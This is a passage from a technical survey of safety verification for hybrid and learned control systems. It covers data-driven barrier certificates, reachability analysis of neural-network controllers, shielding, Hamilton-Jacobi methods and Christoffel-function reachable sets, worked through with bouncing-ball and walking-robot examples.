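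Casablanca and colleagues assume that the next state is a continuous function of the current state, the input and the noise. Whether noise can blur a jump enough to make this assumption unnecessary depends on where the noise enters. For example, let x⁺ = f(x) + zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, where f(x) is 0.5x below x = 0.4 and 0.5x + 0.5 above. For B = x², the expected value of B(x⁺) is 0.05 just below 0.4 and 0.50 just above. The noise spreads out the next state, but the mean of the next state still jumps, and so does the expected value of B(x⁺). Any continuous estimate of that expected value must be wrong by at least about 0.22 near x = 0.4.

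If the noise acts before the jump, as when wind shifts a ball just before it lands, then x⁺ = f(x + noise) and the expected value of B(x⁺) changes smoothly with x. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and B(f(x)) is square-integrable, this expected value lies in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel whose length scale is at most √2·s. The kernel method could then handle a true jump, although the assumption stated for LUCID still excludes it.

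A smooth expected value is not necessarily in the RKHS either. On an interval, the RKHS of the Gaussian (squared-exponential) kernel contains no polynomial except zero, so Casablanca and colleagues incorrectly write that it "encompasses all smooth functions". The allowance for estimation error is valid only for functions in the RKHS, as with the error bounds for Gaussian processes.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier and a neural network controller at the same time. When the barrier indicates a violation, their algorithm replaces the action with the nearest one it predicts is safe. They test it on seven simulated systems, four of which are robots that walk or hop.

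| Robot | State variables | Stated safety probability | Violations during training | Average cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 95.8% | 5,250 | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 91.5% | 7,289 | 0 |
| Ant | 27 | 72.9% | 105,113 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 87.2% | 923 | 0 |

The cost measures safety violations. On the ant, all four comparison methods had costs of 50 or more and earned far less reward than the new algorithm. The new algorithm did worse on the mountain car, which has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Its average cost there was 18.2, the highest of the five methods, and its stated safety probability was 57.2 per cent. The comparison methods give no safety probability.

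Majumdar and colleagues assume that the conditional mean embedding lies in an RKHS. Because their kernel is continuous, the expected barrier value must then be continuous in the state and the action. This may not be true for these robots, which make and break contact with the ground. The assumption might still hold in their tests, because MuJoCo, the simulator behind the walking tasks, softens contact. The expected barrier value would then be a steep function with a large norm.

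The stated probabilities have other weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues bound the estimation error by √(C/N)·(1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ))), where C bounds the kernel's values and 1 − ζ is the confidence. For C = 1, 10,000 transitions and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.034 for both the humanoid, which has 376 state variables, and a pendulum with three. The formula has the usual rate for estimating one distribution from N independent draws. But here every state and action has its own distribution, and the data will hardly ever include two draws from the same one, so the error should depend on how much neighbouring distributions differ. The printed formula for c also takes a minimum over states, although the barrier condition must hold at the worst state. The test results are good evidence that the controllers work in simulation, but the probabilities are not yet reliable bounds for robots with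 contact.

The filter also handles impacts poorly, because it predicts the next state with a linear model fitted to the most recent transitions. Just before a foot lands, those transitions may contain only the swing of the leg, in which case the model does not predict the landing.

### Learning hybrid barriers from demonstrations

Lipschitz arguments can work for a system that jumps if the engineer applies them separately to the flow and the reset. Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, do this for systems with known dynamics. They learn a function B from demonstrations, which are states and inputs recorded while an expert controller keeps the system safe. B is at most zero on the safe set and must satisfy the usual control barrier function condition during flow. At a reset, some permitted input must give B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

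The learner enforces each condition at the recorded states with a margin γ. If the expression in the condition has a Lipschitz constant L, and every state in the region lies within γ/L of a recorded one, the condition holds throughout the region. The flow and reset maps are each locally Lipschitz, so both have finite Lipschitz constants even though the trajectory jumps. The method also needs states where B must be positive, which an algorithm can place in a ring around the demonstrations without the system visiting them.

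The first test is a bouncing ball whose speed must not exceed 2 m/s. It has two artificial inputs, a force in flight and the fraction of its speed it keeps after each bounce. Lindemann and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 5,000 safe states and 4,560 states in the surrounding ring. The trained network satisfied the flow and reset conditions at every recorded state. With a margin of 0.055 and a spacing of 0.02, the expressions in these conditions can have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.75. The theorem requires every point to meet this limit, and 98.74 per cent did, so the result falls slightly short of a proof. The researchers also approximated the Lipschitz constants by the size of the gradient at the data points.

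The second test is the compass-gait walker, a simulated robot with two stiff legs that walks down a slope. Its state consists of the angle and angular velocity of each leg and resets whenever a foot lands. Lindemann and colleagues added motors at the hip and ankle and trained a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons on demonstrations from an energy-based controller. They fixed the starting state of the standing leg, varied that of the swinging leg, and counted a run as successful if the walker took at least eight steps. From one starting state, the walker failed without motor torque but kept walking when the learned filter could intervene. The filter succeeded from a range of starting states similar to that of the energy-based controller, including some where that controller failed.

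These results show that the filter is useful, but eight steps do not establish safety for all time. The theorem also does not apply to the walker, because it requires the learned function to have the right sign on all the labelled states, and the function had the right sign on only most of them.

*Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) allows for model errors by assuming bounds Δ_c on the error of the flow map and Δ_d on the error of the reset map. The flow condition becomes stricter by Δ_c times the size of the gradient of B, and the reset condition becomes B(x⁺) + LΔ_d ≤ 0, where x⁺ is the predicted state and L is a local Lipschitz constant of B. For the drone that must not rebound faster than 2 m/s, B = v − 2 has L = 1. If the predicted rebound speed may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the highest permitted touchdown speed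 falls from 2.5 to 2.375 m/s.

Robey and colleagues take the sets of states where the system flows and jumps as given, so the bounds do not cover an error in the guard. If the height of the floor is uncertain, an engineer would have to require both conditions throughout the strip where the floor might be.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on the same walker. They trained with random disturbances bounded by 0.25 and tested with bounds from 0 to 0.4. On average, the robust filter took more steps than the 2020 version, which did much better than the expert controller. The theorem does not guarantee success for disturbances above 0.25, because they exceed the assumed bound. In another experiment, the hip mass varied between 9.25 and 10.75 while the model used 10, with Δ_c set to 0.1. The researchers note that computing the largest difference between the models could give a more accurate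 bound. The hip mass also changes the reset, since it affects the leg velocities after a foot lands, but the experiment specifies an error bound only for the flow.

Neither version covers dry friction. Lindemann and colleagues leave it to future work, which would replace the differential equation with a set of possible rates of change, as Filippov's definition does.

### Verifying a neural barrier

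A neural network that satisfies the barrier conditions at its training points may violate them elsewhere. Counterexample-guided training alternates between a learner, which fits a network to a finite set of states, and a verifier, which searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training set and fits the network again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the network is a valid barrier for the model.

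For the drone with B = v − 2, the verifier would return states such as the touchdown at 3 m/s, and retraining would move the learner towards a function that limits the speed of descent. The loop may never finish, since each new network can fail at different states.

Passing intervals through a network, instead of single states, checks it over a whole region. Let B(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1, a network with two neurons that equals |x| − 1. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the computed range of B is −1 to −0.8. The true range is −1 to −0.9, because the two neurons are never active together. Splitting the interval at zero gives the exact range, but the number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The computed range always contains the true one, so the check detects every violation but may also report some that don't exist.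 Training can penalise the upper end of the computed range instead of the value at a single point, which favours networks that are easier to verify.

A piece that contains a guard needs a separate check for each mode. In the closed loop whose unknown term w steps up at x = 1, for x from 0.9 to 1.1, |x| − 1 changes at a rate between −0.55 and −0.45 if w = 0. If w = 1, the rate is between +0.45 and +0.55, so the verifier rejects the barrier. The verifier would accept the barrier with the polynomial model m(x) = 0, because it compares the network with the model and has no access to the real system.

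Casablanca and colleagues note in their comparison that FOSSIL, a tool that trains and verifies neural certificates, also needs a model. LUCID can check its finished barrier with an automated solver, but only if the engineer supplies the true dynamics. This check succeeded in the example with x⁺ = 0.5x plus noise.

### Monitoring a barrier while the system runs

An engineer can also test a barrier during operation by checking whether the system's behaviour satisfies the barrier's conditions. For a deterministic system with exact measurements, one violation shows that the model was wrong. If someone replaces the ball's floor with the pinball bumper, the energy certificate rises at the first impact, when it should fall. For a ball dropped from 1 metre, this alarm comes 0.28 seconds before the ball reaches the unsafe height of 1.1 metres, so it is useful only if something can stop the ball in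 that time.

In a noisy system B may rise in a single step by chance, so a monitor has to average over many steps. Adding up all the changes in B along a run doesn't work, because the sum equals the last value minus the first. If B lies between 0 and 1, this sum can never exceed 1, even if the condition fails repeatedly in one part of the state space.

A monitor can avoid this by counting only steps that start in a region chosen in advance, such as the neighbourhood of a suspected guard. If the barrier condition holds, the probability that the average rise over n such steps exceeds the permitted value c by r or more is at most exp(−2nr²), by a standard concentration inequality. For r = 0.2 and a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, the monitor needs 58 steps, and a system close to a guard may fail before it has taken that many bad steps.

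Monitoring cannot detect a mode before it occurs. The robot needs 693 starts to have an even chance of showing the mode that it enters once in 1,000 starts, and the first occurrence may be the accident. After an alarm, the system can switch to a backup controller, as in the simplex architecture of Yang and colleagues. But the set of states from which that controller can recover also comes from a model. If the alarm has just contradicted that same model, the engineer needs separate evidence that the backup still works.

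## Reachable sets computed from a model

Reachability analysis computes where the system goes, whereas a barrier certificate proves safety without computing this. A forward reachable set, defined earlier, is computed from the initial states and proves safety for the computed period if it contains no unsafe state. A backward reachable set contains every state that leads to an unsafe one, so the system is safe if the set contains no initial state.

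Suppose again that heights of 1.1 metres and above are unsafe for the bouncing ball. A rising ball reaches an unsafe height if z + v²/19.62 is at least 1.1. An impact keeps 64 per cent of the energy, so a falling ball reaches an unsafe height after its next bounce if the same sum is at least 1.72. The backward reachable set therefore contains a ball that is half a metre above the floor and falling at 4.9 m/s.

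Both tests remain valid if the computed set is too large, because extra states can only cause a false alarm. For a set of states that can reach a goal, any error must leave out states rather than add them, because the system might not be able to reach the goal from an added state. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) therefore under-approximates the set of states from which a simulated car can safely reach its target.

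### Following a set through an impact

For a hybrid system, the computation advances the current set by a short time step and intersects the result with the guard. It applies the reset to the part that meets the guard, then continues with both the reset part and the part that has not yet crossed. After every step, it checks both parts for unsafe states, including states the system passes through during the step.

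Suppose someone drops the ball from a height between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. In 0.45 seconds, a ball in free fall drops 0.993 metres. Balls released from higher than 0.993 metres are therefore still falling, at 4.41 m/s, and are at most 5.7 centimetres above the floor. Balls released from lower have bounced and are rising at 3.36 to 3.53 m/s, at most 3.4 centimetres above the floor.

A single interval around both parts covers velocities from −4.41 to +3.53 m/s. No ball has a velocity strictly between −4.41 and +3.36 m/s, and this gap makes up 98 per cent of the interval.

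The extra states can stall the computation. For example, a box around both parts contains a ball on the floor moving up at 1 centimetre per second, which would bounce infinitely many times within about 10 milliseconds. But each real ball hits the floor at most once in the next 0.69 seconds.

Keeping the two parts separate solves this problem, but a box around the rising part is still too large. One corner combines the greatest height, 3.4 centimetres, with the greatest velocity, 3.53 m/s, even though the highest balls in this part are the slowest. A ball starting from that corner would rise to 66.9 centimetres, but no real ball in this part rises above 63.6 centimetres.

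An impact scales both heights by the same factor, so this relative error of 5 per cent remains, and further boxes add to it. They add more after each bounce because the gap between the first and last balls' landings grows, from 23 milliseconds at the first impact to 59 at the second, while the flights get shorter. At 3.38 seconds the ball dropped from 0.95 metres has bounced nine times and the ball dropped from 1.05 metres seven times, so even the exact set has three parts. The number of parts grows without limit just before 3.96 seconds, when the ball dropped from 0.95 metres stops bouncing.

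Tools can limit the growth by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, or by merging only parts that have made the same transitions. Merging is often unavoidable because, if every part can split in two at every guard, 20 crossings produce up to about a million parts.

Using a Taylor model instead of a box also helps. The height and velocity of a ball that has bounced once both depend on its starting height. A Taylor model stores them as polynomials in the starting height plus an error interval, so it keeps the relationship between them, which a box loses. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Taylor models can handle guards by domain contraction. For the part of the set that has bounced by 0.45 seconds, this means narrowing the starting heights to between 0.95 and 0.993 metres.

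### Adding a neural-network controller

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading. The reachability tool therefore computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the current set of states, propagates those states through the physical system's dynamics under those inputs for one control period, and repeats.

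A tool that computes reachable sets for a system with a controller has to keep track of which input belongs to which state. For example, if x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, starting from |x| ≤ 1, the state halves at every step. If the tool stores x and u as separate intervals, it adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. After ten steps, the true set is |x| ≤ 0.001, but the computed one is |x| ≤ 58.

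A zonotope avoids this. It is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. Here it represents x as a and u as −0.5a, with the same unknown a, so their sum is exactly 0.5a.

The linear layers of a network map one zonotope exactly to another, but the activation functions do not. If the input s to the common activation max(0, s) lies between −1 and 1, the output stays within 0.25 of the line 0.5s + 0.25. The tool replaces the activation with this line and adds a generator of length 0.25 to cover the error.

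A Taylor model also carries an error through each operation. If a quantity equals x up to an error of 0.1, with x between −1 and 1, its square equals x² up to an error of 0.21. Further multiplications enlarge the error.

In a closed loop, each control period starts with the errors of the previous one. An interval remainder doesn't record how the control input depends on the error, so in the example above it would grow by half at every step while the real state shrinks. Zonotopes can keep track of this dependence by giving each error its own generator. But a network with 60 uncertain neurons adds 60 generators per control period, and the tool eventually has to merge some of them, which loses the dependence again.

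The errors accumulate faster if the controller solves an optimisation problem every control period. Le and colleagues verify controllers that run five steps of gradient descent per period for a planar model of a quadcopter and eight for a pole balanced on a cart. They treat each gradient step as a step of the system, so five seconds of operation involve 250 gradient steps for the quadcopter and 400 for the cart. The formula for one component of the cart's gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. To slow the growth of the remainder, they repeatedly absorb it into the polynomial part of the Taylor model.

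Each polynomial in these tools comes with a remainder, a proved bound on its error, which the learned polynomial of Devonport and colleagues lacks. The tools can prove this bound over the whole set because they are given the formula of the function being approximated. If that function has a step of size J, any correct remainder would be at least J/2. A learned model has only measurements of w, so its band ησ(x) is correct only if w fits the kernel.

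### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare their tools every year in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural-network controllers, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. Several benchmarks include more than one controller or starting set. The results for three of the tools follow.

| Tool | Verified | Proved to violate the requirement | Undecided |
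|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

CORA's total includes a cart-pole system that it verified only after the starting ranges were shrunk to 40 per cent of their original size. The fourth tool, immrax, attempted six instances and modelled the network as reacting continuously instead of once per control period. As a result, immrax found that the single-pendulum system violated its requirement, whereas the other three tools verified that system.

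All four tools took about three seconds or less to prove that a car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. Larger starting sets are much harder to verify. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges one hundredth as wide.

No tool verified the full spacecraft docking task. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew too large to prove anything.

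Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make it faster to verify. On a navigation task, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained one.

Sasaki and colleagues note that the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and that tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation. The category's name includes hybrid systems, but none of the 12 benchmarks includes an impact. The results show how well these tools handle a network in a loop, but provide little evidence about a network that controls a walking robot.

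### Controllers that choose among discrete actions

A controller can make the closed-loop dynamics discontinuous even if the physical system is smooth. Many learned controllers score several actions and choose the one with the highest score. The chosen action changes abruptly at the boundary where the two highest scores are equal, so this boundary acts like a guard.

Suppose a controller adds 0.2 to x if x is below 1 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. If x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, one step moves the states below 1 to between 1.1 and 1.2, and the others to between 0.8 and 0.9. A single interval covering both parts also includes x = 1, which no run can reach in that step.

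The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn. Its original design used a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. Most early verification work checked the networks alone. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They rounded the states that the networks receive, so that each cell of states had one advisory, and worked backwards from collisions. When the proof failed, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, so the failures did not result from pessimistic assumptions.

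The 2026 competition includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory chooses among nine advisories. CROWN-Reach bounds the scores of all nine and verifies that only one advisory is possible for the current set. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms because the system combines discrete time with several networks.

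The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools instead assumed that the pilot follows a fixed strategy. Two of the four initial climb rates were safe when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but only one was safe when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. These results do not prove safety for every series of choices the pilot could make, because an acceleration that looks harmless now may lead to a worse advisory later.

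Some controllers replace the switch with a steep sigmoid curve, which Taylor polynomials approximate poorly over wide intervals. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point. For the standard sigmoid between −4 and 4, the degree-eight Taylor polynomial is off by up to 2.1, about twice the sigmoid's entire range, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.0018. If the sigmoid is made ten times steeper, the widest interval that Taylor polynomials can cover becomes ten times narrower. Chebyshev polynomials can still cover the original interval, but they need roughly ten times the degree.

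Xie and Alanwar tested the Taylor and Chebyshev versions on a loop whose damping changes through a sigmoid. With polynomials of degree four, the Taylor version lost its certificate after 21 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the whole run safe. However, they chose a starting set that was too wide for the Taylor version but not for the Chebyshev version. Across several such loops, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets only 9 to 16 per cent wider. For a system with neural-network control, it could handle sets 25 to 67 per cent wider. The proofs apply to a discrete-time version of each system, so a proof for the continuous system would need an additional error bound.

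*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses learned controllers that assign one fixed action to each rectangular cell of states. The tool encloses the reachable states in boxes and splits these at the cell boundaries. The input within each box is then known exactly, so the tool does not need to bound the output of a network. If the boxes at one step all lie inside those of the previous step, and no box so far has contained an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all time.

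If the check fails, the ReachECO algorithm changes the action in some cells. Changing the last action before an accident is often too late, because a car may already be moving too fast to stop, so the algorithm goes back step by step until it finds actions that avoid the accident. It also records the losing states, from which no available action can prevent an accident.

In a test in which one car follows another, the starting set covered about 96 per cent of all states from which braking can prevent a collision. Given only the states that count as a collision, ReachECO repaired five controllers in an average of 19 seconds and certified them as safe for all time. It changed the action in about 13 per cent of the cells. By comparison, none of the neural-network controllers retrained with a penalty for safety violations was safe in every simulation.

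For another car, 1,000 simulated runs showed no unsafe behaviour, but the reachability check found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues note that the violation may have been a rare event that the simulations missed or a false alarm caused by the over-approximation. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller.

### Shielding a learning controller

A shield also uses losing states, either before or during learning. For each cell of states, it lists the actions that keep the system out of losing cells, and the learner may choose only from that list.

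Suppose the ball must keep bouncing to at least 0.5 metres. The controller can hit it only at the top of a bounce and only at 0.7 metres or higher, and a hit makes the next bounce reach 1.5 metres. A ball that peaks at 0.6 metres meets the requirement, but the controller cannot hit it, so the next bounce reaches only 0.38 metres. Heights from 0.5 to 0.7 metres are therefore losing. If the ball peaks at 1 metre, the controller has to hit it, because otherwise the next bounce peaks at 0.64 metres, which is too low to hit. The controller can skip a hit only if the ball peaks at 1.09 metres or higher.

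If one cell contains all peaks from 1 to 1.2 metres, a correct shield must forbid skipping a hit anywhere in that cell. Smaller cells would allow more freedom but require more computation.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested shields on several systems, including a ball that the controller has to keep bouncing. Computing exactly which cells can follow a given cell is too difficult for many hybrid systems, so they simulated selected states from each cell. The resulting shields performed well in statistical tests but are not proven safe. A shield may permit an unsafe action if a few states in a cell behave differently from the rest and none of them is in the sample. Controllers trained with the shield did better than those that received it after training. A controller trained without a shield can come to rely on actions that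 the shield later blocks.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns a number to each state instead of a list of permitted actions. Let h(x) be a safety function that is negative exactly at the unsafe states. The value function is

V(x) = max over inputs of (min over future times of h).

V(x) is the smallest safety margin the system reaches after starting at x, under the best possible control. If V(x) is at least zero, some controller keeps the system safe when it starts at x. Positive values mean safe here, unlike with the barrier functions above. If there are disturbances, V(x) is the margin under the worst ones.

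A computer can calculate V backwards in time on a grid. At each grid point, it takes the smaller of h(x) and the best value the system can reach a short time later. At a guard, the state changes instantly, so the computer uses the value just after the reset instead.

For the ball with h = 1.1 − z, there is no input to optimise. While the ball rises, V is 1.1 − (z + v²/19.62), the distance between the limit and the top of its flight. A ball that reaches the floor at −4 m/s rebounds at 3.2 m/s and rises to 0.52 metres, so V is 0.58 both just before and just after the impact, even though the state jumps.

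*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to systems with several modes. A foot landing on the ground is a forced transition, so V must equal the value after the reset. A change of gait is a controlled transition, so the calculation takes the larger of the values from switching and from staying. The result includes both the best input and the best time to switch. Borquez, Peng and colleagues also used the method to choose among the gaits of a real four-legged robot.

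V can be discontinuous in a system with impacts. A ball that just clears a wall keeps going, while one a millimetre lower bounces back. If only one of them later reaches an unsafe state, V differs sharply between the two, and interpolating between grid points there gives a value that is wrong for both.

The main limit is the size of the grid. With 100 points per axis, two state variables require 10,000 points, four require 100 million and six require a trillion, which take up 8 terabytes in double precision. Each mode needs its own grid. A grid is feasible for the compass-gait walker, which has four state variables, but the quadrotor has 12 and would need 10²⁴ points.

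For a system without free inputs, V can be computed by simulation instead of on a grid. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) considers robot motions learned from demonstrations, where the state alone determines the velocity. V at a starting state is then the smallest value of h along the run simulated from that state. If the motion is known to converge to a safe target within a certain time, the simulation can stop at that time. The paper proves that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest obstacle-free set that the unmodified motion never leaves. Each simulation determines V for only one starting state, so a guarantee for a whole region needs a formula for V or a proved error bound.

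### When the model is learned

All these methods prove safety for a model. If the model is learned, its error has to enter the computation as a disturbance. Xu and colleagues use this approach for a known nonlinear system. They replace the dynamics near a planned path with linear equations and add the largest possible linearisation error to the set of disturbances. They bound this error using second derivatives, so they assume the dynamics are twice continuously differentiable, which excludes jumps.

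Model error is easy to overlook when the model is itself a learned network. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets for learned dynamics fast enough to plan a robot's movements while it works. They also penalise large reachable sets during training, and test the method on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and on systems with up to 72 dimensions. In their planning problem, they represent sensing errors, model errors and disturbances together as a bounded set of starting states, then compute where the learned network can take those states. If the network wrongly predicts that the robot will touch the block midway through a push, the real block can end up outside the computed set.

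An engineer could add a separate disturbance at every step to cover such errors, but near an uncertain guard the disturbance would have to be as large as the jump. Suppose the learned height of the floor may be wrong by 5 millimetres in either direction, and the ball arrives at −3 m/s. Throughout the resulting 1-centimetre strip, the disturbance has to cover the whole 5.4 m/s change in velocity.

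Representing the uncertainty in the guard itself works much better. The tool allows the reset at any height within the strip and tracks both the balls that have bounced and those that haven't, until every possible ball has bounced. This takes about 3.3 milliseconds. At the end, the possible heights differ by only 1.8 centimetres and the possible velocities by 0.06 m/s.

This method requires a model that contains the floor and a proved bound on the floor's position. The two parts of the reachable set also do not always rejoin. If the learned height of a wall is too uncertain to tell whether the ball clears it, the tool has to follow one part over the wall and the other back from it, and the system is proved safe only if both parts are safe.

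## Reachable sets estimated from sampled trajectories

The methods in the previous section compute reachable sets from a model, so they miss any jump that the model lacks. A more direct approach is to run the real closed loop, or a simulator of it, from many randomly drawn starting states, record where each run ends, and fit an outline around the end states. The engineer doesn't have to write down the dynamics, so the procedure is the same whether the system slides, sticks or bounces during a run.

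*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a polynomial to draw this outline. Devonport and Arcak worked on both this method and the polynomial-kernel method of 2020, and the polynomials in the two methods are closely related.

### Drawing the outline

Let z(x) be the vector of all monomials of the state up to degree k, including the constant 1. For a position p, a velocity v and k = 2, it is (1, p, v, p², pv, v²). Let M be the average of the matrices z(xᵢ)z(xᵢ)ᵀ over the N recorded end states xᵢ. The empirical inverse Christoffel function of order k is

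C(x) = z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x).

This is a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree 2k. For a single state variable and k = 1, it equals 1 + (x − x̄)²/s², where x̄ is the mean of the end states and s² their variance, so it measures how far x lies from the mean.

Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, give an equivalent definition of C that explains the higher orders. Among all polynomials of degree k that equal 1 at x, the smallest mean square over the end states is 1/C(x). C(x) is therefore large if one of these polynomials stays close to zero at the end states.

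Devonport and colleagues turn C into a set by computing its largest value α among the recorded end states and keeping every x with C(x) ≤ α, so the set contains all of those end states. Because the set is defined by a polynomial inequality, sum-of-squares programming can test whether it overlaps an unsafe region that is also described by polynomials.

### The sampling guarantee

For n state variables, Devonport and colleagues require

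N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + D ln(40/ε)), where D = (n + 2k)!/(n! (2k)!).

With confidence 1 − δ, a new run then ends outside the set with probability at most ε. D, the number of coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, limits how many different sets the method can produce, and therefore the chance that one of them contains all the samples but misses much of the distribution.

Tebjou and colleagues call this theorem a conjecture, because the same samples determine both M and α. Their doubt seems unfounded, since the bound holds for all sets of this polynomial form at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

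The first test estimated the reachable set of the Duffing oscillator, a driven oscillator with chaotic motion, 100 time units after the start. For k = 10, ε = 5 per cent and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 156,626 runs. The computation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a 96-core machine, because the runs are independent and can be done in parallel. The estimated set closely matched the region covered by the end states and left out a hole in its interior. Only about one of 46,052 new end states fell outside the estimated set.

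The number of samples required grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, order four requires 2,009,600 samples. If only the horizontal position and height matter, the engineer can ignore the other four variables and needs 32,292 samples. A third test used a traffic model whose equations have kinks because the flow between road segments is the smallest of several quantities. The estimated outline of the reachable set was tighter than the best possible box around the set.

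### The same polynomial as an error bar

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process contains almost the same expression. For the kernel z(x)ᵀz(y) and noise variance σₙ², rearranging the variance formula gives

σ(x)² = (σₙ²/N) · z(x)ᵀ (M + (σₙ²/N) I)⁻¹ z(x).

If M is invertible, the added multiple of I becomes negligible as N grows, and σ(x)² approaches σₙ²/N times C(x). The 2020 method's kernel leaves out the constant 1 and gives its monomials different weights, but the weights cancel in this limit.

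An earlier example used 100 measurements between −0.5 and 0.5 and the kernel xy, so z(x) is just x. C(x) is then about 12x², and the variance is 0.0001C(x). At x = 1.2, the error band was ±0.125, but the prediction was wrong by 1. If the same 100 numbers were end states, α would be 2.9 and C(1.2) would be about 17, so the method would correctly place 1.2 far outside the data.

The outline's guarantee does not require the map from starting state to end state to be continuous or to belong to an RKHS. The outline only has to contain most new end states, and these come from the same distribution as the recorded ones even if the map jumps. An error bar, however, has to bound an unknown function at unmeasured states, so it depends on how the function behaves there.

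In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021) use the link to reduce the number of samples needed. They condition a Gaussian process on the label zero at every end state. Each function g drawn from this process defines a random set, the states where g² stays below a chosen level. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average probability that these random sets miss a fresh end state. The probability that the outline itself misses one is at most 3.15 times as high. For the Duffing oscillator with ε = 10 per cent, the number of runs falls from 70,307 to 11,000.

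They also add a small multiple of I to M so that M always has an inverse, even for systems that stick. If every brick on the ramp has come to rest, all the end states have v = 0. The polynomial v is then zero at every one of them, and M would have no inverse without the added term.

### Reachable sets with a gap

A jump can split the reachable set, as it did when some balls had bounced and others had not. If x starts uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and one step takes it to 0.1x + sign(x), the end states lie either between −1.1 and −1 or between 1 and 1.1.

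With many samples, the order-one outline is the whole interval from −1.1 to 1.1. It contains every end state, so the guarantee holds, but no run can reach 91 per cent of the interval, and an obstacle at x = 0 would cause a false alarm. At order two, C(0) is 332, far above α = 5.2, so the outline excludes x = 0 and splits into two pieces, with |x| between 0.997 and 1.1.

The difference follows from the equivalent definition of C. Excluding the gap requires a polynomial that is 1 in the middle and close to zero on both sides, which no straight line can be. A parabola can meet these conditions if the two pieces are narrow, but if they run from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, it cannot stay close to zero across their whole width. In that case, x = 0 remains inside the outline up to order five and drops out at order six.

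C only has to rise above α somewhere in the gap, which has a fixed width, whereas a polynomial model of the dynamics has to approximate the jump itself. If the degree is too low, the set is too large, but the guarantee still holds.

### Conformal prediction

Tebjou and colleagues obtain a much stronger guarantee from the same polynomial by splitting the samples. They compute M from a training set and choose α as the largest value of C on a separate calibration set. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of calibration scores to decide how large a prediction set must be. The score of an end state x is C(x).

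If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution does not depend on their order, a fresh score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. With 99 calibration runs, it is therefore the largest of all 100 with probability 1 per cent, ignoring ties. This figure averages over all possible calibration sets. An engineer who has only one needs the stronger statement that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of a miss is at most

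1 − δ^(1/N),

where N now counts only the calibration runs. For N = 99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 4.5 per cent. Unlike the 2021 bound, it depends on neither the number of state variables nor the order of the polynomial.

Runs from independently drawn starting states are exchangeable if the controller and conditions stay the same. Successive states of one run generally are not. For example, the peaks of a bouncing ball get lower each time, so their order matters. A thousand time steps from one run therefore do not count as a thousand calibration samples.

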